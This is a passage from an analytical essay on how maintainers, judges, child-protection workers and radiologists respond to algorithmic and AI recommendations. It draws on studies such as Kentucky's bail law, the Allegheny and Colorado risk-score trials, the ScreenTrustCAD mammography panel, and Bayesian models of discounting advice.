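Anthropic also has too few people to check findings. Poireault reports that by October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. These maintainers get warnings sooner but have to check them themselves. Delay is also a problem because other people find the same flaws in the meantime, and the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates.

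Accurate severity ratings would help maintainers decide what to read first. Among findings rated by both maintainers and Anthropic's model Claude, maintainers classed 51.3% as high or critical, while Claude classed 91.5% that way, so many that its ratings would do little to help maintainers prioritize.

### Telling distrust of the source from lack of time

A maintainer discounts by source if she gives a report less weight because an AI wrote it. If she is only short of time, she may believe the report completely and still leave it unanswered. The eleven unfixed curl bugs are a clear case of too little time, because the team had already agreed that they were real.

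Curl's rules are consistent with this. They sort reports by severity rather than by author, and Stenberg writes that the new limit of two open code contributions per person applies whether or not the person uses AI. Now that every report involves AI, knowing that AI was used no longer helps the team tell good reports from bad. The vulnerability disclosure policy does ask people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text, but a short report saves reading time even for a maintainer who trusts it.

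The posts are Stenberg's own account, and he may underestimate how much the style of a report affects him. Curl's maintainers also have unusual reasons to treat every report fairly, including paying customers who expect secure releases. Maintainers with less at stake may delete anything that looks machine-written. To measure that, researchers would have to send maintainers reports that differ only in whether they show signs of AI authorship.

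The number of unfixed findings across Glasswing doesn't show whether maintainers distrust the reports or lack time to read them, because the reports stay open either way. Better evidence comes from the maintainers themselves, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. More people to write and test fixes would help them more than proof that the model is accurate.

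## Bail and child-protection decisions: the effect of the label apart from the score

A maintainer who sees the word "critical" on a bug report learns that the model rates the bug as severe. She also knows she will look careless if she sets the report aside and someone exploits the bug. If she fixes it at once, an observer can't tell whether she acted on the information or out of fear of blame. Most studies of flags have this problem because the label and the new information arrive together.

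To isolate the effect of the label, researchers need to compare two groups of people who have the same information about a case, except that one group also gets a recommendation. Suppose every judge in a court hears that a defendant is "moderate risk", and a randomly chosen half also hear "release recommended". Any systematic difference between the two groups' decisions comes from the recommendation. A change in Kentucky's bail law came fairly close to this experiment.

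### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the person from jail before trial. A court officer phones the judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a decision within a few minutes. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant has to post to get out.

According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976. The version that took effect in March 2011 was a checklist on which officers added up points for factors such as pending cases and earlier failures to appear in court. They told the judge only the risk level, which was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The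 checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level in about 131,000 cases. Before the law took effect, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half.

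Low- and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, those just below the boundary were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. They had the milder label, and fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation, equal to about 40% of the 16% release rate among defendants with 14 points.

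The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been responding to new information. Albright estimated how many by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap between the two levels there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

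People arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points provide another check, because a judge can see without an algorithm that they are low risk. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66%.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the data cover less than three months before the law and few defendants scored above the upper boundary. This recommendation also had unusual authority because it came from the state legislature, and judges could tell from it that the legislature wanted more releases. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate categories, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14.

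Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

### Cover for a mistake and a penalty for defiance

Albright argues that the recommendation changed how much blame judges expected. People can see a judge's mistake when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release helps protect her from blame because she can say she followed the advice set out in law.

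McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty for errors made by going against a recommendation. Cover is the reverse, a reduced penalty for errors made by following one, and both move the threshold for acting. Suppose a judge counts needlessly jailing a defendant as one unit of harm and releasing someone who commits a crime as four. With no recommendation, she should release anyone whose risk of committing a crime is below 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

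| | Cost to the judge if a released defendant offends | She releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 4 | 20% |
| Recommendation to detain, with a penalty of 5 for an error against it | 9 | 10% |
| Recommendation to release, which halves the blame | 2 | 33% |

The judge releases a defendant with a 15% risk unless the system recommends detention, and keeps one with a 25% risk in jail unless it recommends release. In both cases, the recommendation can change the decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk.

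The penalty version can also apply to a recommendation to release, by raising the penalty for jailing someone needlessly. But McLaughlin and Spiess note that this mistake rarely attracts scrutiny, since nobody sees how the person would have behaved if released. Cover is therefore the more natural explanation for Kentucky.

Fear of blame can lead a judge to ignore her own information about a defendant. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge and the algorithm each have a private random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half. If wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone are equally harmful, a judge working alone gets 25% of cases wrong, and one who treats the recommendation purely as information gets 12.5% wrong. A judge who never dares to release anyone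 against a recommendation to detain gets 18.75% wrong, so she loses half the benefit of the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this behavior makes giving a recommendation worse than giving none. They suggest issuing a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily.

A label effect isn't always a distortion. If judges had been setting money bail mainly to avoid blame, a label that gave them cover would bring their decisions closer to what the public wants.

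Albright did not measure blame directly, and other explanations remain possible. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid the small effort of stating a reason. They may also have changed their beliefs about the risk. A judge who hears "moderate risk" doesn't know what probability that means, and she might infer from a law that recommends release that the probability is lower than she had assumed. (Experiments on fact-checking measure how far beliefs move after a recommendation that gives no probability.) But a change in beliefs fits poorly with the misdemeanour cases, where judges had little left to learn about the risk. In another version of the paper's abstract, Albright says more broadly that recommendations change the cost of certain decisions.

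Evidence from elections supports the idea that concern about blame affects judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. An approaching election doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, so the judges probably weren't responding to better information. However, they may have become tougher on dangerous-looking defendants with or without a recommendation.

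### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Child-protection agencies get far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Hotline workers decide which families to "screen in", meaning send for investigation. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but workers could screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

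A software fault then caused some of the family's records to count as zero, so workers saw wrong scores for some referrals. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers screened in 66% of all referrals labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

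The workers seem to have been right to worry about the underrated families. After investigators visited, the agency provided services to more than half of the underrated families in that score range, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers could do this without noticing the fault, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the original records. But someone who ignored the score would produce the same pattern, just as a radiologist who never looks at the AI's output can appear to reject its errors. The main evidence that workers did use the tool is that they screened in more of the referrals whose correct score was in the mandatory range, from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards.

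Within that group, workers screened in about the same share of referrals whether the displayed score was right or far too low. If the label had caused the whole increase, they should have screened in a smaller share of the referrals that wrongly lacked it. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to take family history more seriously in general. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out some other change at the agency, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of one in its policies or the types of calls it received.

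Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except in the highest score range, they screened in families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct. By contrast, radiologists in the mammography experiments did worst when the AI marked nothing. The difference may be because a hotline worker hears the allegation whatever the score, while a radiologist has to find an unmarked tumour herself.

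### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home within two years. The score came with no recommendation, and teams could already look up nearly all the information behind it. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

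Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries (0.034 fewer per child, from an average of 0.166), though the data are compatible with anything from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in removals from home or in new reports to the agency.

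Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and the rate at each level of the score hardly changed, so they did not achieve this by investigating the children with the highest scores. One reason the rates hardly changed is that the score did not reflect the new allegation, which often determines whether the law allows or requires an investigation. Another is that the agency already knew many high-scoring families. About 30% of the children with the top score had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

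Instead, teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits that suggested harm than the children the control group decided not to investigate. The agency investigated neither set of children, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11%, compared with 6% in the control group.

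Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, including those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what had changed. The shifts in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word lists with that explanation in mind.

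The trial doesn't show whether the number itself mattered. When teams tried to open a score and found it temporarily unavailable, outcomes were about the same as in the control group, so consulting the tool was probably not enough to change them. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any score, high or low, would have reminded teams to think about family history. To test this, researchers would have to show some teams a plain reminder without a score.

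### A second trial, and a test of colours

Decision-makers followed the score more closely in another recent trial. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a score across 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The supervisors may have relied on the score more because they were making a different decision from the Colorado teams, but neither trial tested that. Both trials compared a score with no score, so they can't separate the effect of a label from that of the score.

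Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, came closer to isolating the label's effect. In a large county in the western United States, screening teams saw a score from 1 to 20, a category from "very low" to "very high", and a colour from green to red. The agency had not told teams how to respond to each colour, but red could easily look like advice to investigate. The researchers had the exact probabilities behind the scores, so they could compare referrals that were almost equally risky but had different colours.

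The colour made no detectable difference at most of the boundaries. Referrals just inside the red band were more likely to be investigated, and more likely to be investigated formally, than those just across the boundary in the orange band. But moving from "very low" to "low" risk seemed to make an investigation less likely, the opposite of what a higher-risk label would be expected to do. With four boundaries and two outcomes, an isolated jump could be due to chance. The displayed score also changes by a point at each boundary, so the red result may not be due to the colour alone.

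In the same county, access to the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families, and the effect faded over time. That finding is less secure because the researchers relied on a comparison between morning and afternoon meetings, but unreliable timestamps meant they could not tell the two apart in the period before the tool arrived. Vaithianathan and colleagues also developed the tool that Grimon and Mills tested.

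### Do judges lean on labels more than caseworkers do?

The figures in the Kentucky and Allegheny studies differ less than they first seem to. The studies appear to conflict because judges in Kentucky followed a label that gave them little new information, while hotline workers in Allegheny corrected one that was wrong.

| | Kentucky judges | Allegheny hotline workers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Release without money bail | Investigate |
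| How often they took it before the change | 31% | 58% |
| How often they took it afterwards | About 46% | 71% |
| What an override required | A brief reason | A supervisor's approval |
| Relevant facts the tool lacked | Probably few | The caller's allegation |

The judges still set money bail for about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it, so they often rejected the recommendation. The increases are also similar, at about 15 and 13 percentage points, although the Allegheny figure combines the effects of the score and the label. A person can give a label some weight in every case and still reject it when she has a strong reason. Albright measured how much decisions changed on average, while De-Arteaga and colleagues examined which recommendations people rejected.

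Even a large effect on bail decisions may do little to reduce the number of people in jail, because some defendants given money bail pay it and go home anyway. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms based on risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

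The formal requirements for an override don't seem to explain much. They were far stricter in Allegheny, where a worker had to persuade a supervisor, yet the increase there was no larger than in Kentucky.

Judges and caseworkers may differ more in how good their overrides are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A hotline worker knows what the caller has just said, which the score leaves out. Kentucky's checklist already covered the charge and the defendant's record, so a judge on a short phone call probably had little to add. But the comparison is biased in favor of the hotline workers, because the tool they were correcting was faulty and the judges' tool was working.

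Knowing more about a case doesn't always stop people from being influenced by a label, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Albright both cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing in Maryland, where officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. The errors affected the sentences judges imposed, even though a sentencing judge normally knows far more about a case than a judge setting bail by phone. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly lenient than one that was mistakenly harsh.

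Accountability probably matters too, but its effect could go either way. A bail judge decides alone, while the Colorado teams had to agree unanimously and could share the blame. Caseworkers also have good reason to fear blame, since a child may die after they decide not to investigate. By McLaughlin and Spiess's logic, a "mandatory" label should have made workers afraid enough of that decision to accept nearly every such referral, but they screened out a third.

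Limited capacity may explain why. Allegheny's overall screen-in rate stayed around 45% after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many families as it could. A worker who accepts every "mandatory" referral to protect herself leaves fewer investigators for other children, so she has to decide which labels to believe. Kentucky's judges had no such limit on how many defendants they could release without money bail, so following the recommendation for one didn't mean denying release to another.

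## The ScreenTrustCAD trial: AI flags recalled less often than colleagues' flags

The recommendations in Kentucky and Allegheny all came from software, so those studies can't show whether people would have treated the same advice differently if a colleague had given it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial in Stockholm, radiologists judged flags from both colleagues and an AI.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists and an AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, each assessed every mammogram between April 2021 and June 2022. Neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the AI's. If any of the three flagged the examination, a panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's score and its outline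 of any suspicious region. Its members were whichever radiologists were available, so they could include someone who had already read that mammogram.

The AI found nearly as many cancers as the two radiologists did together, while flagging 23% fewer examinations. Among 55,581 women, its flags led to 246 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists' flags led to 250. Flags from all three readers together led to 269.

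In March 2025, Dembrower and colleagues published a second analysis in *Radiology*. It covered 54,991 women and compared the panel's decisions according to who had flagged the examination. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* report the results. The last column below shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of flags.

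| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

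The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet the women it recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled after one radiologist's flag. When two of the three readers agreed, the panel likewise recalled more of the women whom both radiologists had flagged, but found far more cancer among those whom the AI and one radiologist had flagged.

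Many of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged were serious. Eleven were invasive, and five of those were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. These two counts come from subtracting the two-reader results from the three-reader results in the 2023 paper. The AI had outlined the right spot in all 19 cases.

### From a higher yield to undue discounting

Dembrower and colleagues wrote that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support", depending on whether it came from the AI or a fellow radiologist. The argument is that the panel must have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, because it recalled few AI-flagged women and found cancer in many of those it recalled. If it had applied the same standard to both sources, it would have recalled more AI-flagged women and found more cancers.

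The recall rates and yields are simple counts, but as in PRAIM, these averages are weak evidence about borderline cases. Suppose a panel judges every woman's cancer risk perfectly and recalls anyone whose risk is above 2%, whoever flagged her. Among the AI's flags, 86 women have a 22% risk and the other 1,800 have a 0.3% risk. Among the single radiologist's flags, 263 women have a 3.4% risk and the other 1,595 have a 0.3% risk. This panel would produce roughly the published figures while treating both sources alike. If it recalled one more AI-flagged woman, her risk would be 0.3%, even though the AI-flagged women it had already recalled had a 22% risk.

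Economists call this problem inframarginality. It also arises when they use the results of police searches to test for discrimination.

This innocent explanation requires the AI's flags to include a few convincing ones and many that a radiologist can easily reject. There is some evidence that they do. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a different AI in Germany and found no cancers among the examinations it had flagged only for calcium deposits scoring below 75 out of 100. A panel that learned to dismiss such flags would have a low recall rate and a high yield.

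The innocent explanation is less plausible when two readers agreed. Among women recalled after both radiologists but not the AI had flagged them, only 2.5% had cancer, so the panel was evidently willing to recall women at about that risk. The AI and one radiologist agreed in flagging 632 women, nearly one in ten of whom had cancer, yet the panel declined to recall 388 of the 632. If it was applying the same standard, it must have been very good at identifying which women in this high-risk group had almost no chance of having cancer.

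The cancers found per flag support the argument less than they seem to. The AI's rate was twice that of a single radiologist, but the two groups had only 28 cancers in total, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eleven. The rates are also minimums, because they leave out any cancers among the women the panel didn't recall. The panel recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI, so a larger share of that group could have had undiscovered cancers.

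Another possible interpretation of the figures is that the panel gave too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. It recalled 623 women flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI, and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 recalls. Among women flagged only by the AI, it took fewer than five recalls to find each cancer. The panel could see that the AI had not flagged the 623 women, and could perhaps have spared many of them further tests. In the mammography experiments with marked images, by contrast, radiologists seemed to rely too much on the absence of a mark. One difference is that a colleague had already pointed to something suspicious in these 623 cases, so the panel would have had to dismiss a specific finding to avoid a recall.

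### What the panel could see and what it knew

The panel may have rejected AI flags because it couldn't see anything wrong. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted by AuntMinnie, that these mammograms may contain signs "that are less obvious for a radiologist". Two radiologists had already found nothing suspicious in any examination that only the AI flagged, whereas if one radiologist had flagged it, that radiologist had seen something, and panel members with similar training were more likely to see it too.

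This would explain the panel's behaviour without any distrust of the AI, but it wouldn't necessarily justify the decisions. Clearing every woman who has an AI flag but no visible abnormality is right if these women almost never have cancer, but if they have it often enough to warrant recall, the panel is discounting the flag.

In the 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel may also have leaned towards clearing these examinations because it knew two radiologists had already done so. Those readings are evidence that a panel should consider. But two radiologists had cleared every woman in the AI-only group, and the panel still found one cancer per 100 flags there. That rate already accounts for the two negative readings, so a panel that lowered its estimate further because of them would be counting the same evidence twice.

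The discussion may also have favoured human flags. A radiologist who had flagged an examination could explain what she had seen if she was on the panel, whereas the AI provided only a score and an outline. A panel member who had already cleared the examination would have to reverse her own decision to accept the AI's flag. The published figures don't separate panels that included one of the original readers from those that didn't.

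The AI may also have flagged more weak cases than PRAIM's software did. In Stockholm, 3.4% of the women had a flag from the AI and from no other reader, whereas PRAIM's alert appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists accepted PRAIM's alert 48% of the time.

### The 1,800 women whom the panel didn't recall

Only follow-up can show how many of the dismissed AI flags were correct. Dembrower and colleagues planned to check for cancers diagnosed in the 23 months after screening, a period that ended in May 2024 for the last women in the trial. In the 2025 paper, they still described this analysis as future work.

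To recall AI-flagged women as often as those flagged by one radiologist, the panel would have had to recall about 180 more. Cancer was found in 3.4% of the women recalled after the radiologist's flags, so the extra recalls would have been as productive if about six of the 180 women had cancer. If follow-up found at least six cancers among the 180 dismissed women with the highest AI scores, in the places the AI had outlined, this would be good evidence that the panel had set a stricter standard for the AI. The total among all 1,800 dismissed women would be less informative. It would have to reach about 61 to match the radiologist's yield, but a smaller total could still include a high-risk group that the panel should have recalled.

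Even these results would need careful interpretation. Some cancers found within two years would have been too small to confirm at screening, and others would not yet have existed. Some that were present would remain undiagnosed until the next mammogram. Researchers would also have to follow the 1,595 women whom one radiologist had flagged and the panel then cleared, since the panel may have missed cancers among them too.

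The closest substitute for the missing follow-up is a British study. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose health records covered the next 39 months. They replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google and had 22 readers, working in pairs, decide the cases that needed a panel. The readers' decisions didn't affect the women's care.

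The pairs overruled the AI's flags on 2,400 women, of whom 93 (3.9%) had cancer or later developed it. The original screening found 13 of these cancers, 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and the next screening found the other 52.

The AI can flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place. The researchers knew the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked it correctly in 44 cases, though 20 of these also had misleading boxes elsewhere. In four more, the woman had several tumours and the AI marked only some. In the remaining 36, it missed the location entirely. Excluding those 36 lowers the share of overruled flags that pointed to a real cancer to a little over 2%. At that rate, Stockholm's 1,800 dismissed flags would include roughly 40 cancers. The true number could be quite different, because the trials used different software and the British women waited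 three years between screenings.

The readers often had a sensible reason to overrule the AI, because they could see a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't analyse. A spot that hasn't changed for years is less worrying than a new one. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the AI cases that went to a panel. For these women, comparing images may have wrongly reassured the readers, but it probably also helped them reject many false alarms in other cases.

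Panels also dismissed many early warnings from people. Of the cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening, two human readers had flagged 15.4%, but panels recalled patients for only 5.9%. With one human reader and the AI, the figures were 32.4% and 8.8%. Panels therefore rejected about 62% of the early warnings from two human readers and 73% of those from one human reader and the AI. The gap is consistent with some extra scepticism towards the AI, but panels rejected most early warnings in both arrangements, which suggests that early signs of cancer are hard to confirm regardless of who flags them.

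The German trial suggests what might happen if a panel recalled more AI-flagged women. Lehnen and colleagues used their AI as a third reader for 15,356 women. Subtracting the results for the two radiologists from those for all three readers leaves 861 examinations that only the AI flagged. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%) and found ten cancers.

| | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only flags that led to a recall | 4.6% | 17% |
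| Cancer among women recalled after an AI-only flag | 22% | 7% |
| Cancer among women recalled after a radiologist's flag, with or without the AI | 15% | 15% |
| Cancers found per 100 AI-only flags | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The German panel recalled nearly four times as large a share of the AI's flags but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the flags in the two trials were alike, Stockholm's panel would have needed about 127 more recalls per 1,000 flags to find one or two more cancers. Those extra recalls would have found fewer cancers per recall than the panel's recalls of a single radiologist's flags, which would count against the claim that it unduly discounted the AI. But the German panel found only ten cancers this way, which is too few to rely on, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 per 100 flags. The software and the women's ages also differed. All nine invasive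 cancers that only the German AI flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly, so the count may overstate how much finding them early helped the women.

A hospital could learn more quickly by giving a different test to some of the women whose flags were dismissed. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan. The AI in that trial predicted risk, so we can't use its results to work out how many of Insight MMG's flags were correct. But scanning a random sample of women with dismissed flags would show how many had a tumour that MRI could detect, whether or not a panel could see it on the mammogram.

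### Second readers who corrected the AI more often

Scepticism towards an AI does no harm when the AI is wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues asked four radiologists to check first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader had drawn boxes around suspicious areas, and the second reader could accept them, reject them or add new ones. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which.

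Final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done the first reading. They concluded that second readers were more willing to overturn the AI's mistakes than a colleague's.

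The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the radiologists'. Second readers rejected 63% of its false boxes around large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those around benign masses. The statistical comparison accounted for whether a first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was. If the radiologists' false alarms more often involved ambiguous masses, second readers who trusted both sources equally would still have corrected fewer of them.

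Second readers also rejected 13 correct AI flags and no correct human ones. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. In six of the 13 cases, the second reader didn't know the flag had come from an AI, so open distrust of AI can't explain all the rejections. All the boxes looked alike, although a reader might have guessed the source from their position or number.

More than a third of the women in this test had cancer, a much higher share than the Stockholm panel saw. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists flagged 34% of a set of 758 examinations during ordinary screening, but 59% when radiologists read the same examinations in a study with many cancers. Readers who expect to find cancer may accept a faint AI flag that they would reject in a clinic.

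### The same advice under a human or an AI label

Sossavi and colleagues concealed the source in half of the cases, which let them test the effect of the label itself. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of the AI's readings when they knew an AI had made them, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They rejected correct AI flags about equally often, seven times with the label and six times without it. The label therefore seems to have made them more critical of bad advice without making them reject more good advice, although 13 rejections are too few to rule out a modest increase.

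An earlier experiment found that labelling advice as coming from an AI affected physicians' opinions more clearly than their decisions. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made participants' diagnoses less accurate under either label. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists might therefore wrongly conclude that they were too sceptical to be misled by an AI.

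Outside medicine, an AI label can make advice more persuasive. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to identical numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

When Warren and colleagues surveyed 21 readers after the British study, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve mentioned cases with earlier mammograms. A reader could have these specific complaints and still trust the AI's other flags.

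The Stockholm panel always had access to the AI's results, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the finding itself. A hospital could separate them by showing panels every flagged region in the same outline and revealing the source in a random half of cases. If panels recalled fewer AI-flagged women only when they knew the source, the label would be responsible. If they recalled fewer either way, the cause would be in the images, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not help them see what it had found.

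## Radiologists given AI probabilities: measuring how far advice is discounted

The Stockholm panel's recall decisions can't show how far it discounted the AI's flags. Researchers can measure discounting more directly by asking doctors for probabilities with and without the AI's advice, but they need a standard for how much those estimates should change.

### How far an estimate should move

The standard for a correct change of mind is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. The odds of an illness are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The AI's signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that signal for ill patients than for healthy ones. Then:

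posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and the AI gives a signal six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. The doctor's odds should rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

To measure how far a doctor discounts the signal, we can put a weight, w, on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

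log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + w × log(likelihood ratio)

A weight of one is correct, a weight of zero means ignoring the AI, and anything in between means discounting it. With a weight of one half, the doctor counts the ratio of 6 as only its square root, about 2.4. Her odds rise to 0.61, or a probability of 38%. If she treats patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 50%, she won't treat this one, though she would have with a weight of one.

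She still does no worse than she would have done without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, prove that this holds for anyone whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight. Such a person wastes good advice but never overreacts, so whenever the advice changes her decision, it changes it to the one a perfect user of the same information would have made.

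### Two readings of the same image

The calculation above assumes that the AI's signal is based entirely on evidence the doctor hasn't already considered. In radiology that is rarely true, because she and the AI have examined the same X-ray. If her 20% estimate already reflects a faint shadow on the lung, and the AI is mostly responding to that shadow too, multiplying her odds by 6 counts the shadow twice.

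She should instead compare how often the AI gives this signal for ill and healthy patients whose X-rays looked the same to her. If the signal is only twice as common among the ill ones, her odds should rise to 0.5, a probability of 33%. A doctor who ignores the overlap and goes to 60% has given the AI far too much influence. Agarwal and colleagues call this neglect of shared information "signal dependence neglect".

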